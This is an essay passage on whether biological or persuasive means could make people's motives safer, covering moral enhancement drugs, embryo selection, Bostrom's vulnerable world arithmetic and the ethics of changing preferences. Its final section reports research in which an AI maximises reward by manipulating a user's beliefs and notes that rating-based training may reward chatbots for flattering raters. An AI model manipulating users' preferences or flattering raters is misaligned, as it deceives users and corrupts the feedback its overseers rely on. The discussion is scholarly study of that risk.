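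Again, this was a single dose. Millions of people take drugs like citalopram every day, and countries that prescribe a lot of them haven't become noticeably gentler. This comparison is crude because people who take antidepressants differ in many ways from those who don't, but a large moral effect should be easy to see.

### Psychedelics

Many users of psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, say that a single experience permanently changed their outlook. Surveys of users can't establish whether the drugs have this effect, because people who choose to take them may have been unusual to begin with.

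Lyons and Carhart-Harris reported in 2018 that patients with depression became less authoritarian after psilocybin therapy. The seven patients had all chosen the treatment rather than being randomly assigned to it. By the final follow-up, 7 to 12 months later, the change was no longer statistically significant. Recovering from depression might also change a person's views, even if the drug has no direct effect on those views.

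A controlled experiment in 2017 was less encouraging. Pokorny and colleagues gave 32 healthy volunteers psilocybin on one occasion and a placebo on another. Psilocybin increased their emotional empathy, but their answers to moral dilemmas didn't detectably change. So a drug that increases people's empathy may not change their moral decisions, at least over a few hours.

Poor blinding is a serious weakness in this research, because people can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic. Volunteers who expect to become more open or compassionate may report that they have. A convincing test of political change would need hundreds of people, random assignment, a comparison drug with noticeable effects, and months of follow-up. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan for a review of the ethical arguments, also raises the old problem of deciding which changes would count as moral.

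### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and can test their DNA before choosing one. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over choosing at random is roughly:

gain = *i*(*n*) × √*R*² × SD/√2

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *i*(*n*) is the average number of standard deviations (SD) by which the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. For ten draws it is 1.54. *R*² is the share of the trait's variance that the score predicts, and its square root is the correlation between score and trait. Dividing by √2 adjusts for siblings having about half the genetic variance of strangers.

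With ten embryos and an assumed *R*² of 5 per cent, the gain is 1.54 × 0.224 × 0.707, or about 0.24 SD.

| Embryos | Gain if *R*² is 5% | Gain if *R*² is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 SD | 0.04 SD |
| 5 | 0.18 SD | 0.08 SD |
| 10 | 0.24 SD | 0.11 SD |
| 20 | 0.30 SD | 0.13 SD |

Doubling the number of embryos from 10 to 20 adds very little. These figures also apply only if the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which often doesn't happen.

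For social traits, 5 per cent is probably too high. The score for years of schooling, which Okbay and colleagues built in 2022 from the DNA of about three million people, is one of the best for any behaviour. It predicts 12 to 16 per cent of the differences in schooling between unrelated people. Part of that comes from family circumstances that are linked to the parents' genes and shared by siblings. When the researchers allowed for the parents' own scores, the association fell by about half. The percentage predicted depends on the square of the association, so that leaves 3 or 4 per cent for choosing among siblings.

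Scores for social dispositions are weaker. In 2019 Karlsson Linnér and colleagues used data on more than a million people to build a score for willingness to take risks, and it predicted at most 1.6 per cent of the differences between strangers. The useful figure within families is likely to be lower, so the last column of the table is a better guide. Edwards and colleagues predicted differences in siblings' social attitudes, but they used scores for test performance and schooling, so parents who selected on those scores would mainly be selecting for schooling.

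The method is also slow. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 1.6 per cent of the world's population. If every one of them came from the best of ten embryos and gained the full 0.24 SD, the world average would move by less than 0.04 SD after ten years, and all of the change would be in children. Even in rich countries, only a few per cent of births follow IVF. If 3 per cent of newborns gained 0.24 SD, the average for that year's babies would rise by 0.007 SD.

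Embryo selection would also do little to make people more alike. If the score has an *R*² of 5 per cent, differences in the score between siblings account for 2.5 per cent of the trait's total variance. Always choosing the top-scoring embryo would remove about two thirds of that, reducing the trait's standard deviation by less than 1 per cent.

Editing genes could in principle produce larger changes. But thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, so an editor would have to know which ones cause the trait and safely change many of them.

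### What a uniform change would need

Someone who wanted to change the whole world's motives biologically would first have to decide which changes to aim for. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) finds no consensus about which features an enhancement should have. This matters in practice because a drug that increases one moral motive can weaken another, as the citalopram results show.

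For a biological intervention to steer a whole population, people would have to respond to it alike, and so far they don't. Oxytocin seems to affect mainly distrustful people, while citalopram had its strongest effect on people who were already empathetic. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which the hormone increased donations among men who had experienced more adversity in childhood. As the title indicates, it had the opposite effect on other men.

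As with persuasion, uneven responses can increase disagreement even when a treatment works on average. Suppose a drug raises altruism by 0.3 SD on average, but individual responses also vary with an SD of 0.3, regardless of how altruistic people were to begin with. If everyone takes it, the spread of altruism widens by about 4 per cent, and one person in six becomes less altruistic.

Nearly everyone would also have to take a drug for altruism. The smallpox campaign that Persson and Savulescu describe took ten years and had to cover every country, even though one dose of the vaccine protected the recipient for years. In 2024, according to the World Health Organization and UNICEF, about 85 per cent of the world's infants received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A drug for altruism would mainly benefit people other than those taking it, and if its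 effects wore off as oxytocin's do, people would have to keep taking it for life.

Finally, someone could use the same science for the opposite purpose. In the 2015 electric shock experiment, levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, removed volunteers' tendency to pay more to spare a stranger than to spare themselves. Sparrow thinks governments and others are much more likely to use behaviour-shaping technologies for ill than for good. A state might give its citizens a drug that made them more trusting but exempt its soldiers and police. Because a trusting country is easier to cheat, even a well-meaning government would have a reason to wait until its rivals had treated their populations.

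## Would changing what people want make civilisation safer?

Making most people a little kinder would leave a few unchanged. How much those few matter depends on how many people it takes to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom considers this when he sets out the vulnerable world hypothesis, and concludes that changing preferences would offer "only very partial protection".

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless at least one of three present conditions changes. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the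 loss of over half the world's economic output for more than a decade. The three conditions are these: states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law; countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together; and people have a wide range of motives, with a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation if they could.

Bostrom's main illustration of the vulnerable world hypothesis is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough, hundreds of people would probably have destroyed a city each. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

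How much changing people's motives could help depends on whether the danger comes from individuals, a few states, or the combined effect of many people's small acts. It would do little to prevent a disastrous accident in an experiment that everyone thought was worth doing.

### Why halving the number of would-be destroyers helps so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from individuals by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. In a world of 8 billion people, devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths. That would take 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, 12 if each could kill 100 million, and only one if a single attacker could kill everybody. Bostrom treats each tenfold step in destructiveness as roughly equally likely.

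Suppose 10,000 people want to destroy civilisation, and a new weapon might require anywhere from one attacker to 10,000, with each of the four tenfold steps equally likely. At first there are enough attackers for any such weapon. Halving their number to 5,000 prevents disaster only if the weapon requires more than 5,000. The range from 5,000 to 10,000 is one doubling, which is 0.301 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 2 = 0.301). It therefore covers 0.301/4 of the possibilities, or 7.5 per cent. With *k* tenfold steps instead of four:

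reduction in risk = 0.301/*k*

Bostrom doesn't give this formula, but it reproduces the estimate. Three tenfold steps give 10 per cent and six give 5 per cent. Much larger reductions in the residual also leave a lot of the risk in place:

| Would-be destroyers left, out of 10,000 | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 75% |

Even this may be too generous, because the formula assumes that some weapons would require almost everyone in the residual. At Bostrom's figure of more than one person in a million, the residual would contain more than 8,000 people. If the least destructive weapon required 1,200 attackers, cutting the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent no attacks, because enough people would remain to use any of the weapons.

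A different model makes changing motives look more useful. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, assumes that a single attack is enough to end civilisation, that *E* people have the means to carry one out, and that each has a probability *P* of doing so in any given year. The median time until civilisation ends is then about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, so halving *P* doubles that time.

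As a rough guide to *E*, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques in eight years. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median time until this happened would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). Halving each person's chance would extend that to only 7.7 years. In this model, improving people's motives helps most when the danger is already small. If the combined risk from everyone were 0.1 per cent a year, halving it would cut the chance of disaster over a century from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent.

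*P* also includes folly, incompetence and unsafe equipment, which better motives wouldn't remove. Sotos also points out that the average can mislead, because if one capable person is certain to act, it makes no difference how peaceful everyone else is.

### A small shift can empty much of a tail, on paper

If destructiveness were a single trait that followed a bell curve, and only people more than 5 standard deviations (SD) above the mean would try to end civilisation, there would be about 2,290 such people in a population of 8 billion. The table shows what would happen if steering made everyone less destructive by the same amount, or made the whole population more alike. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a trait.

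| Change in the population | People still beyond the threshold | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,290 | None |
| Average falls by 0.034 SD | 1,920 | 2% |
| Average falls by 0.36 SD | 330 | 25% |
| Spread shrinks by 10% | 110 | 39% |

The last column again assumes that the number of attackers required is spread evenly on a log scale, this time from one to 2,290. The two shifts in the average match two effects measured in the basic income experiment: that of eight weeks with a subtly persuasive chatbot and that of one openly persuasive conversation.

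Moving a bell curve by 0.36 SD removes 85 per cent of the people beyond the 5 SD threshold, because the curve falls so steeply there. Shrinking the spread removes even more, because it moves the most extreme people furthest. But even 110 people are far too many if a weapon requires only ten.

These results assume that everyone moves by the same amount. If the effect averaged 0.36 SD but varied between people with an SD of 0.36, regardless of where they started, about 1,830 people would remain beyond the threshold instead of 330. As with the imagined altruism drug, uneven responses widen the spread, which here cancels most of the benefit in the tail.

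### Why real extremes may be harder to move

Bell curves tend to arise when many small influences add up. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes motives that often have rarer and stronger causes, such as a delusion of being commanded to end the world, or a personal trauma that turns into hatred of humanity. With causes like these, the tail may contain more people than a bell curve predicts, and a general improvement in attitudes may not affect them.

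Suppose another 8,000 people, in addition to the 2,290 in the bell curve's tail, want to destroy civilisation for reasons like these and don't respond to persuasion. Shifting everyone else by 0.36 SD would reduce the total from 10,290 to 8,330, a fall of 19 per cent, compared with 85 per cent without the extra 8,000. The risk would fall by only about 2 per cent.

Some of these people also think of destruction as a moral duty. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to bring on an apocalypse from which its leader would emerge as a new Christ. Some extreme environmentalists want humanity to disappear for the sake of other species. Kallenborn and Ackerman also discuss negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most. In a strong version of this view, ending all human life could be an act of altruism. They know of no violent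 group that has adopted this version, but it is a reason to doubt that the greater compassion advocates of moral enhancement hope to produce would always make people less dangerous.

Technology can also lower the threshold. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people, but *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* warns that this record may mislead because such attacks are becoming possible with less knowledge, talent, money and motivation. If easier tools lowered the threshold in the example from 5 SD to 4.5, the number of people beyond it would rise from 2,290 to about 27,000. Even after a favourable shift of 0.36 SD, about 4,700 would remain beyond it, roughly double the original number.

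### Wanting to and being able to

Someone who wants to cause mass destruction is dangerous only if they have the means. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests that motive and ability may rarely occur in the same person, since someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will change this by guiding a disturbed loner through work that now takes an expert.

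If one person in a million has the motive, 180,000 people have the ability, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is about 0.18. If everyone had the ability, it would be about 8,000. Halving the number of people with the motive would then only reduce it to about 4,000.

Amodei thinks the best objection to this worry is that people with the means to attack may still not do so. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and may take more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", partly because a loner's motives can change for any reason or none. If they can, any improvement in those motives would also be hard to rely on.

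The evidence on both sides is thin. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened when it was written, which is one reason experts still disagree about the danger. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will destroy humanity in the near to medium term. At present, an attack on that scale would probably require a group, whose members would usually have to share an ideology that favoured destroying the world, and few ideologies do.

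### Screening people who have dangerous access

The case for paying attention to motives is much stronger when only a small group has the means. Bostrom suggests that a black-ball technology might at first require special equipment and expertise, so for several years only scientists in certain laboratories could use it. Screening those scientists more closely could then reduce the risk appreciably and give others time to prepare more lasting defences.

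Screening a small group also makes mistakes easier to tolerate. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless people, screening 180,000 researchers would wrongly keep about 1,800 of them away from dangerous work. Screening everyone in the world would flag about 80 million people, nearly all of them harmless.

American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess the suitability of employees with access to them, and federal agencies vet those employees too. Access control became more important after the anthrax attacks of 2001, which Amodei says a biodefence researcher, Bruce Ivins, seems to have carried out. If so, the attacker was one of the people trusted with access. Bostrom identifies two further weaknesses in these controls. A determined person can look for a country with laxer rules, and the rules concentrate on samples of microorganisms although information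 and technology increasingly matter more.

The most practical version of the proposal is screening, which changes who has access without changing what anyone wants. It therefore doesn't require a technology that steers people's values.

### A few leaders with reason to fear each other

When the danger comes from states, the outlook of just two people may matter most. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, a country that attacks first can destroy its rival's nuclear weapons and suffer fairly little harm itself. Even if neither side wants a war, each may attack because it fears that the other is about to.

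Suppose a leader rates the loss from suffering a first strike at 100 and the loss from launching one at 20. Attacking looks better than waiting if the leader thinks the rival is more than 20 per cent likely to attack. If the leader came to care more about the other country's people, and rated the loss from launching a strike at 60, that threshold would rise to 60 per cent. A rival who could see this change would have less to fear, and so less reason to attack first.

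Bostrom thinks the scenario would be much less alarming if the two countries regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Such a change would be difficult, but easier than changing the minds of almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. It also wouldn't have to reach every citizen, although a leader's successor might not share the same outlook.

The number of people whose preferences matter can also be larger than it seems. Bostrom cites evidence that for much of the Cold War, American presidents delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command. During the August 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases, so Gorbachev's own wish for peace would not have protected anyone.

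### When a small gain tempts half the world

The third danger involves ordinary motives. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. The threat resembles climate change, in which tiny individual contributions add up to a large total.

Mass persuasion suits this danger best, because the typical person's views matter more here than the extremes. A thousand fanatics who take the action make no difference if most people refuse. But Bostrom suspects that a gain of less than 1 per cent would be enough to tempt half of humanity. For someone who earns £30,000 a year, 1 per cent is £300.

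If people became more altruistic, so that it took a gain of 2 per cent of income rather than 1 per cent to tempt half of them, this would prevent disaster only when the gain was between 1 and 2 per cent. A technology that saved people 5 per cent of their income would still be disastrous. If possible gains were spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to 100 per cent of income, the change would prevent about 15 per cent of disasters (0.301/2). Even that would require doubling the annual sacrifice that people around the world were willing to make, in competition with advertisers, religions, schools and everyone else who tries to influence them.

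Bostrom bases the 1 per cent figure partly on how little most people give to global charities. But many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, so they may give up more to avoid contributing to a catastrophe than they would donate to stop one.

A government could also remove the temptation with a tax. If the action saves someone £300, a £300 tax cancels the gain for selfish and generous people alike. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues for using self-interest in this way because collective safety shouldn't depend on altruism alone. Bostrom says enforcement needn't be perfect, since a few people can break the rule without causing a disaster. Getting enough countries to adopt such a tax is harder.

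### Better motives alongside other safeguards

Bostrom doubts that changing preferences would be enough, but he thinks it could be a useful addition to other safeguards. In Sotos's model, the benefits of changing preferences multiply with those of limiting access. If the number of people with the means to destroy civilisation fell to a tenth and each became half as likely to use them, civilisation's median survival time would be 20 times as long.

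Limiting access would probably contribute most of that gain. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* estimates that 2,755 people and families could afford to create a civilisation-ending plague if it cost a billion dollars. If each had the same one-in-a-million chance of attacking per year, the median survival time would be 251 years, instead of 3.8 years with 180,000 capable people. Changing motives could achieve the same result only by making each of those 180,000 people about 65 times less likely to attack, and no known method comes close to that.

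A shift in the average could also help indirectly. Bostrom suggests that if many people became slightly more benevolent, societies might cooperate better and support stronger safeguards, even if nobody in the apocalyptic residual changed. Persuasion can change opinions on particular policies, so it might help build support for these safeguards.

One such policy would require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders for pathogens. Amodei reports that in an MIT study, 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu, and that American federal law didn't require screening. Persuading legislators to require it would probably do more good than trying to make every potential customer harmless. The effect would also last longer, because a law can stay in force after enthusiasm for it fades.

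### Could the safeguards create new enemies?

Bostrom mainly proposes stronger global governance and policing backed by constant surveillance, not changing people's motives. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, isn't a fixed group, and that oppressive government helps to create it. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and who invites aliens to invade the Earth.

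If Ćirković is right, surveillance could radicalise some of the people it was meant to stop, and governments might respond with more surveillance. Ćirković recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people who might otherwise try to destroy civilisation. Even if some people still wanted to destroy it, this could give civilisation more time.

The argument gives a plausible reason why the number of would-be destroyers might change, but doesn't estimate by how much. A novel can't show that oppression produces many people like Ye Wenjie, and Kallenborn and Ackerman list other causes, including mental illness, that also exist in free societies. Bostrom's arithmetic also applies to deradicalisation. Even if it halved the number of would-be destroyers, a weapon that required only one attacker would be as dangerous as before.

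Nielsen raises a more basic doubt with a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even without much stronger policing and governance. If this is true, there is far less reason to change people's motives for the sake of safety. Nielsen believed something like this for most of his life, but thinks the past century of science is a reason to take the opposite view seriously. Experiments can't easily settle the question, because it concerns technologies that nobody has invented yet.

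While this question remains open, the possible harm from intervening matters as well as the possible benefit. Ćirković's worry about surveillance could apply equally to compulsory moral enhancement or an official campaign to change people's values. A government might make millions of people slightly more peaceful while giving a few of those who resisted a reason to hate the society that tried to change them.

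## By whose standard would changed preferences be better?

Suppose a government campaign could make citizens more peaceful without driving anyone to violence. The government would still need a reason to call the change an improvement. People changed by the campaign would probably approve because they now care more about peace, but those it hasn't reached might object because they still have their old priorities.

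Changeable preferences are a problem for any planner who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Such a planner can give people more of what they want or get them to want what they already have. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, borrows the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. If preferences can adapt without limit, every policy will satisfy them, so the planner can't use preference satisfaction to choose between policies. Elster also thinks the fox would have been better off with the grapes, even if it copes well without them.

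### When each set of preferences approves of itself

Imagine a town council that can build either a tram line or a road. Residents score each option by how much they want it.

| | Tram | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Scores today | 8 | 4 |
| Scores after a campaign for the road | 3 | 9 |

Today's residents want the tram and would vote against a campaign that would make them want the road. After the campaign, they want the road and are glad the council ran the campaign. If the council was going to build the road anyway, the campaign raises satisfaction from 4 to 9 without improving the road. The 9 is also higher than the 8 the tram would have earned, but that comparison assumes a point represents the same amount of satisfaction before and after the campaign.

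The scores also don't show why people changed their minds. The scores would be the same whether the campaign truthfully told people that the tram would flood every winter or invented the floods.

### Asking people before, afterwards, or both

The case for using people's earlier preferences as the standard is that the steerer hasn't had a chance to tamper with them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a government that nudges a contentedly childless person into adopting. (A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people without removing any options.) The new parent bonds with the child and is delighted. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people judge themselves better off afterwards. This nudge passes that test, even though the government pushed someone towards a life they didn't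 want and changed what they want in the process.

But earlier preferences can be mistaken or out of date. Some Canadians who condemned homosexuality in 2000 later changed their minds, and by their earlier standards, their tolerance would be a moral failure. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that AI systems that hold users closely to their past preferences will become less suited to the world as it changes.

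A person may not have a single earlier preference to consult. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in several sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was harder. Some had started to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to waver at random. An AI that learned from only one session would treat tired and considered answers the same way.

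Later preferences have the advantage of experience, since a parent knows what parenthood is like. But sometimes people are almost certain to approve of a choice later, whether or not it was a good one. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and wouldn't swap it for another, so she'll be glad she went ahead, but that is a terrible reason not to wait.

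Requiring approval both before and afterwards would rule out the first adoption and Deborah's choice, but Pettigrew shows that it still isn't enough. He gives each life a number for how much the person values it:

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, afterwards | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, afterwards | 8 | 12 |

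The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, yet ends up with a life worth 12 to them when they could have had one worth 120.

### Giving weight to every self

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to take a weighted average of their values. Suppose someone gives their present self three times the weight of their future self. For the happy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 and staying childless is worth 12, so the nudge is acceptable. For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and staying childless is worth 120, so the nudge fails. Pettigrew requires a nudge to pass this kind of test both before and after it happens.

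The result depends heavily on how intensely the future self feels. Adoption comes out ahead even if the happy parent's future self gets a weight of only about 3 per cent. In the town, the road scores 5.25 and the tram 8 under the same three-to-one weights, so the campaign fails. It would pass if it made residents fanatical enough to score the road above 20, so a steerer could meet the standard by intensifying the new preference.

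Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to a future self they don't recognise, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. That would exclude many fanatical future selves, but it also lets people use their present values to decide which future values count.

A government would also have to know what weights people use, and many people have never chosen any. For those people, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it. This is hard to establish even for one person, and a national campaign reaches millions who would weigh their future selves differently, so the same message could be acceptable for some and not for others.

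### What people would want if they knew more

Thaler and Sunstein's test is more demanding than asking people how they feel. It depends on what they would say if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. A campaign that relied on invented floods would fail the test, because residents who knew the truth wouldn't thank the council for it.

Someone still has to decide which habits are irrational. Pettigrew considers a worker who could raise a monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200 but cares little about life after retirement. The test removes this lack of concern and supports the nudge if caring so little is an error, but keeps it if it is a legitimate preference. Pettigrew thinks the government should nearly always use the worker's own view of what is rational.

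Full information wouldn't settle the adoption case either, because the childless person and the happy parent could know every fact about parenthood and still disagree. Some philosophers add that people must endorse their aims after reflecting on how they acquired them, but Pettigrew points out that the nudged parent could do that too.

### Judging how a preference formed

Elster objects to the cause of the fox's preference. The fox dislikes the grapes only because it can't have them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defines adaptive preference formation as an unconscious change in what we want in response to the options we have. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster sees it as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Someone who gives up a hopeless ambition after thinking it over is not adapting in this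 sense.

If residents warmed to the road because they had lost hope of a tram, their score of 9 is poor evidence that the road serves them well. Poor or oppressed people might likewise report being content. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raise their own objections to adaptive preferences. They judge how well people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. This makes it harder for a planner to use people's contentment to hide deprivation, but someone has to decide which capabilities matter.

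Few writers dismiss adaptive preferences altogether, as Breakey notes. Most of what people want is partly a response to the options they had. Knowing how a preference formed doesn't settle whether it is good, because a fair process can produce cruel values and an unfair one can produce kind ones.

### An AI that can change what its user wants

Engineers face the same choice of standard when they tell an AI system what to maximise. In the usual mathematical model, a system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the action change the scoring as well:

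(state, preferences, action) → (next state, next preferences)

"Preferences" here covers everything in a person's mind that affects how they rate what happens, including beliefs and emotions.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, exposing him at every one of *n* steps earns −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is more than 0 when there are at least three steps. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases in which preferences can change once and never change back. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead scores highest by changing them.

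They compare eight possible objectives. The middle column shows what each would recommend for Bob, assuming he starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| What the AI maximises | Convert Bob? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences held at the time | Yes, given three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Satisfaction by final preferences | Yes, even in one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
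| Satisfaction by initial preferences | No | Can lock those preferences in |
| Satisfaction by the preferences people would have had without the AI | No | Gives up on improving them any further |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | No | May leave the AI little to do |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | No | Still rewards clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
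| Only what every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | No | May permit nothing but inaction |

Most of these objectives leave Bob's preferences alone, but they fail in other examples. In one that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves his initial preferences will encourage him, and he'll come to hate the life it helped him choose. So an objective that ignores later preferences can still give an AI a reason to change them.

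These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues do see a resemblance to how companies commonly train chatbots. Training on people's ratings of finished replies is close to using final preferences, and it could reward a chatbot for flattering the people who rate it.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. Suppose the AI takes Bob on long walks, which he dreads at first and later loves. The scores could be the same, but many people would now side with the later Bob.

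The last objective in the table avoids taking sides by requiring unanimity among all the people Bob could become, which gives each of them a veto. A more powerful persuader could turn Bob into more kinds of person, so it would face more vetoes and be allowed to do less.

### Limiting influence without banning it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that a rule that usually recommends inaction is too cautious to be useful, because AI systems will influence people anyway. They propose letting a system serve its users as long as it doesn't set their short-term wants against their deeper commitments, lead them to outcomes they would later regret, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When the system is unsure what users want, it should keep their options open.

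They would also limit how far a system may move people's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline. The baseline might be little or no intervention or, for an AI tutor, what a human tutor would have done.

The rule about facts looks the most workable, because it doesn't require anyone to settle a moral disagreement. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments might well have broken it, since they made so many inaccurate claims. The regret test is weaker because it uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so a converted Bob would pass it.

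A cap treats good and bad influence alike. China's new politics textbooks would have fallen within a cap of 0.25 standard deviations at any one time. Kanwal and Tran's formula also compares expected preferences, so a regulator who applied it to a population's average would miss a campaign that divided the public without moving the average.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone still has to choose the baseline and the limits, and that these choices are partly moral. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

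### Are present values special?

One response is to leave people's values as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) challenge anyone who takes that view by default. If you think it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quality, you are claiming that its present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a coincidence, so the claim needs an explanation. Without one, you may just be favouring whatever exists now.

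People seem to have this bias. In one study that Bostrom and Ord cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with reliable service, 60 per cent chose what they already had and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that group, 58 per cent preferred to keep the less reliable service.

Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss intelligence, but their reversal test also applies to altruism. Someone who opposes making people slightly kinder should say whether making them slightly less kind would be an improvement. They could reasonably answer that the disruption the change might cause, or its risks, would outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord, for example, see no point in making everyone four inches taller, since people would have to redesign clothes, buildings and vehicles.

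A second version deals with those answers. Suppose foreign propaganda is about to make a country less trusting, and a government campaign exactly cancels its effect. Years later the propaganda stops, and trust starts to rise above its original level. If the government should not now run a campaign to reduce trust, there is some reason to think the original campaign would have had good results even without the propaganda.

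The test works less well for values than for intelligence. A person can judge whether more intelligence would be useful without changing what counts as useful. But someone who values tradition moderately will tend to think that caring much more or much less about it would be a mistake, even if they have no bias, because they are judging by their own values. The test is also of little use for very large changes. And because it assesses only consequences, it doesn't address the objection that the government has no right to produce trust, even if trust would be a good thing.

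### Who may steer, and how

Many institutions already shape what people want. Carroll and colleagues list advertising, political campaigns, therapy, education and government units that design nudges. Kanwal and Tran add efforts to discourage smoking, and schools that teach tolerance and fairness. They conclude that institutions should take responsibility for influence they can't avoid.

Pettigrew agrees that nobody forms their aims entirely on their own, but he objects to governments deciding those aims for people, which he compares to compulsory party propaganda in schools. His concern is the government's power, and he suggests that the objection may extend to anyone with very great power over a person's life. That could include a company whose chatbot advises millions. Some liberals reject such influence on principle, while others expect it to turn out badly by the citizens' own standards.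 Rulers may also have their own reasons for wanting a particular distribution of opinion.

Critics therefore often care less about whether an influence changes people than about whether the people affected can see it, answer it and undo it. Adverts do fairly well by this standard, because viewers know that someone is selling something and rivals can advertise too. The Chinese textbooks were used openly, but students couldn't opt out of them. Most of the people whose X feeds researchers altered didn't notice, so they wouldn't have known to object if a company had done the same without asking. People given moral enhancement covertly wouldn't know to object either.

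Undoing a change in preferences is hard because enough people must still want to undo it. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking a user again later may not help, since Bob, once converted, will ask for more conspiracy theories. A referendum held after a successful campaign has the same weakness. Voting beforehand gives adults some protection, but young children may have no settled view to consult, so schools need other safeguards, such as teaching more than one side.

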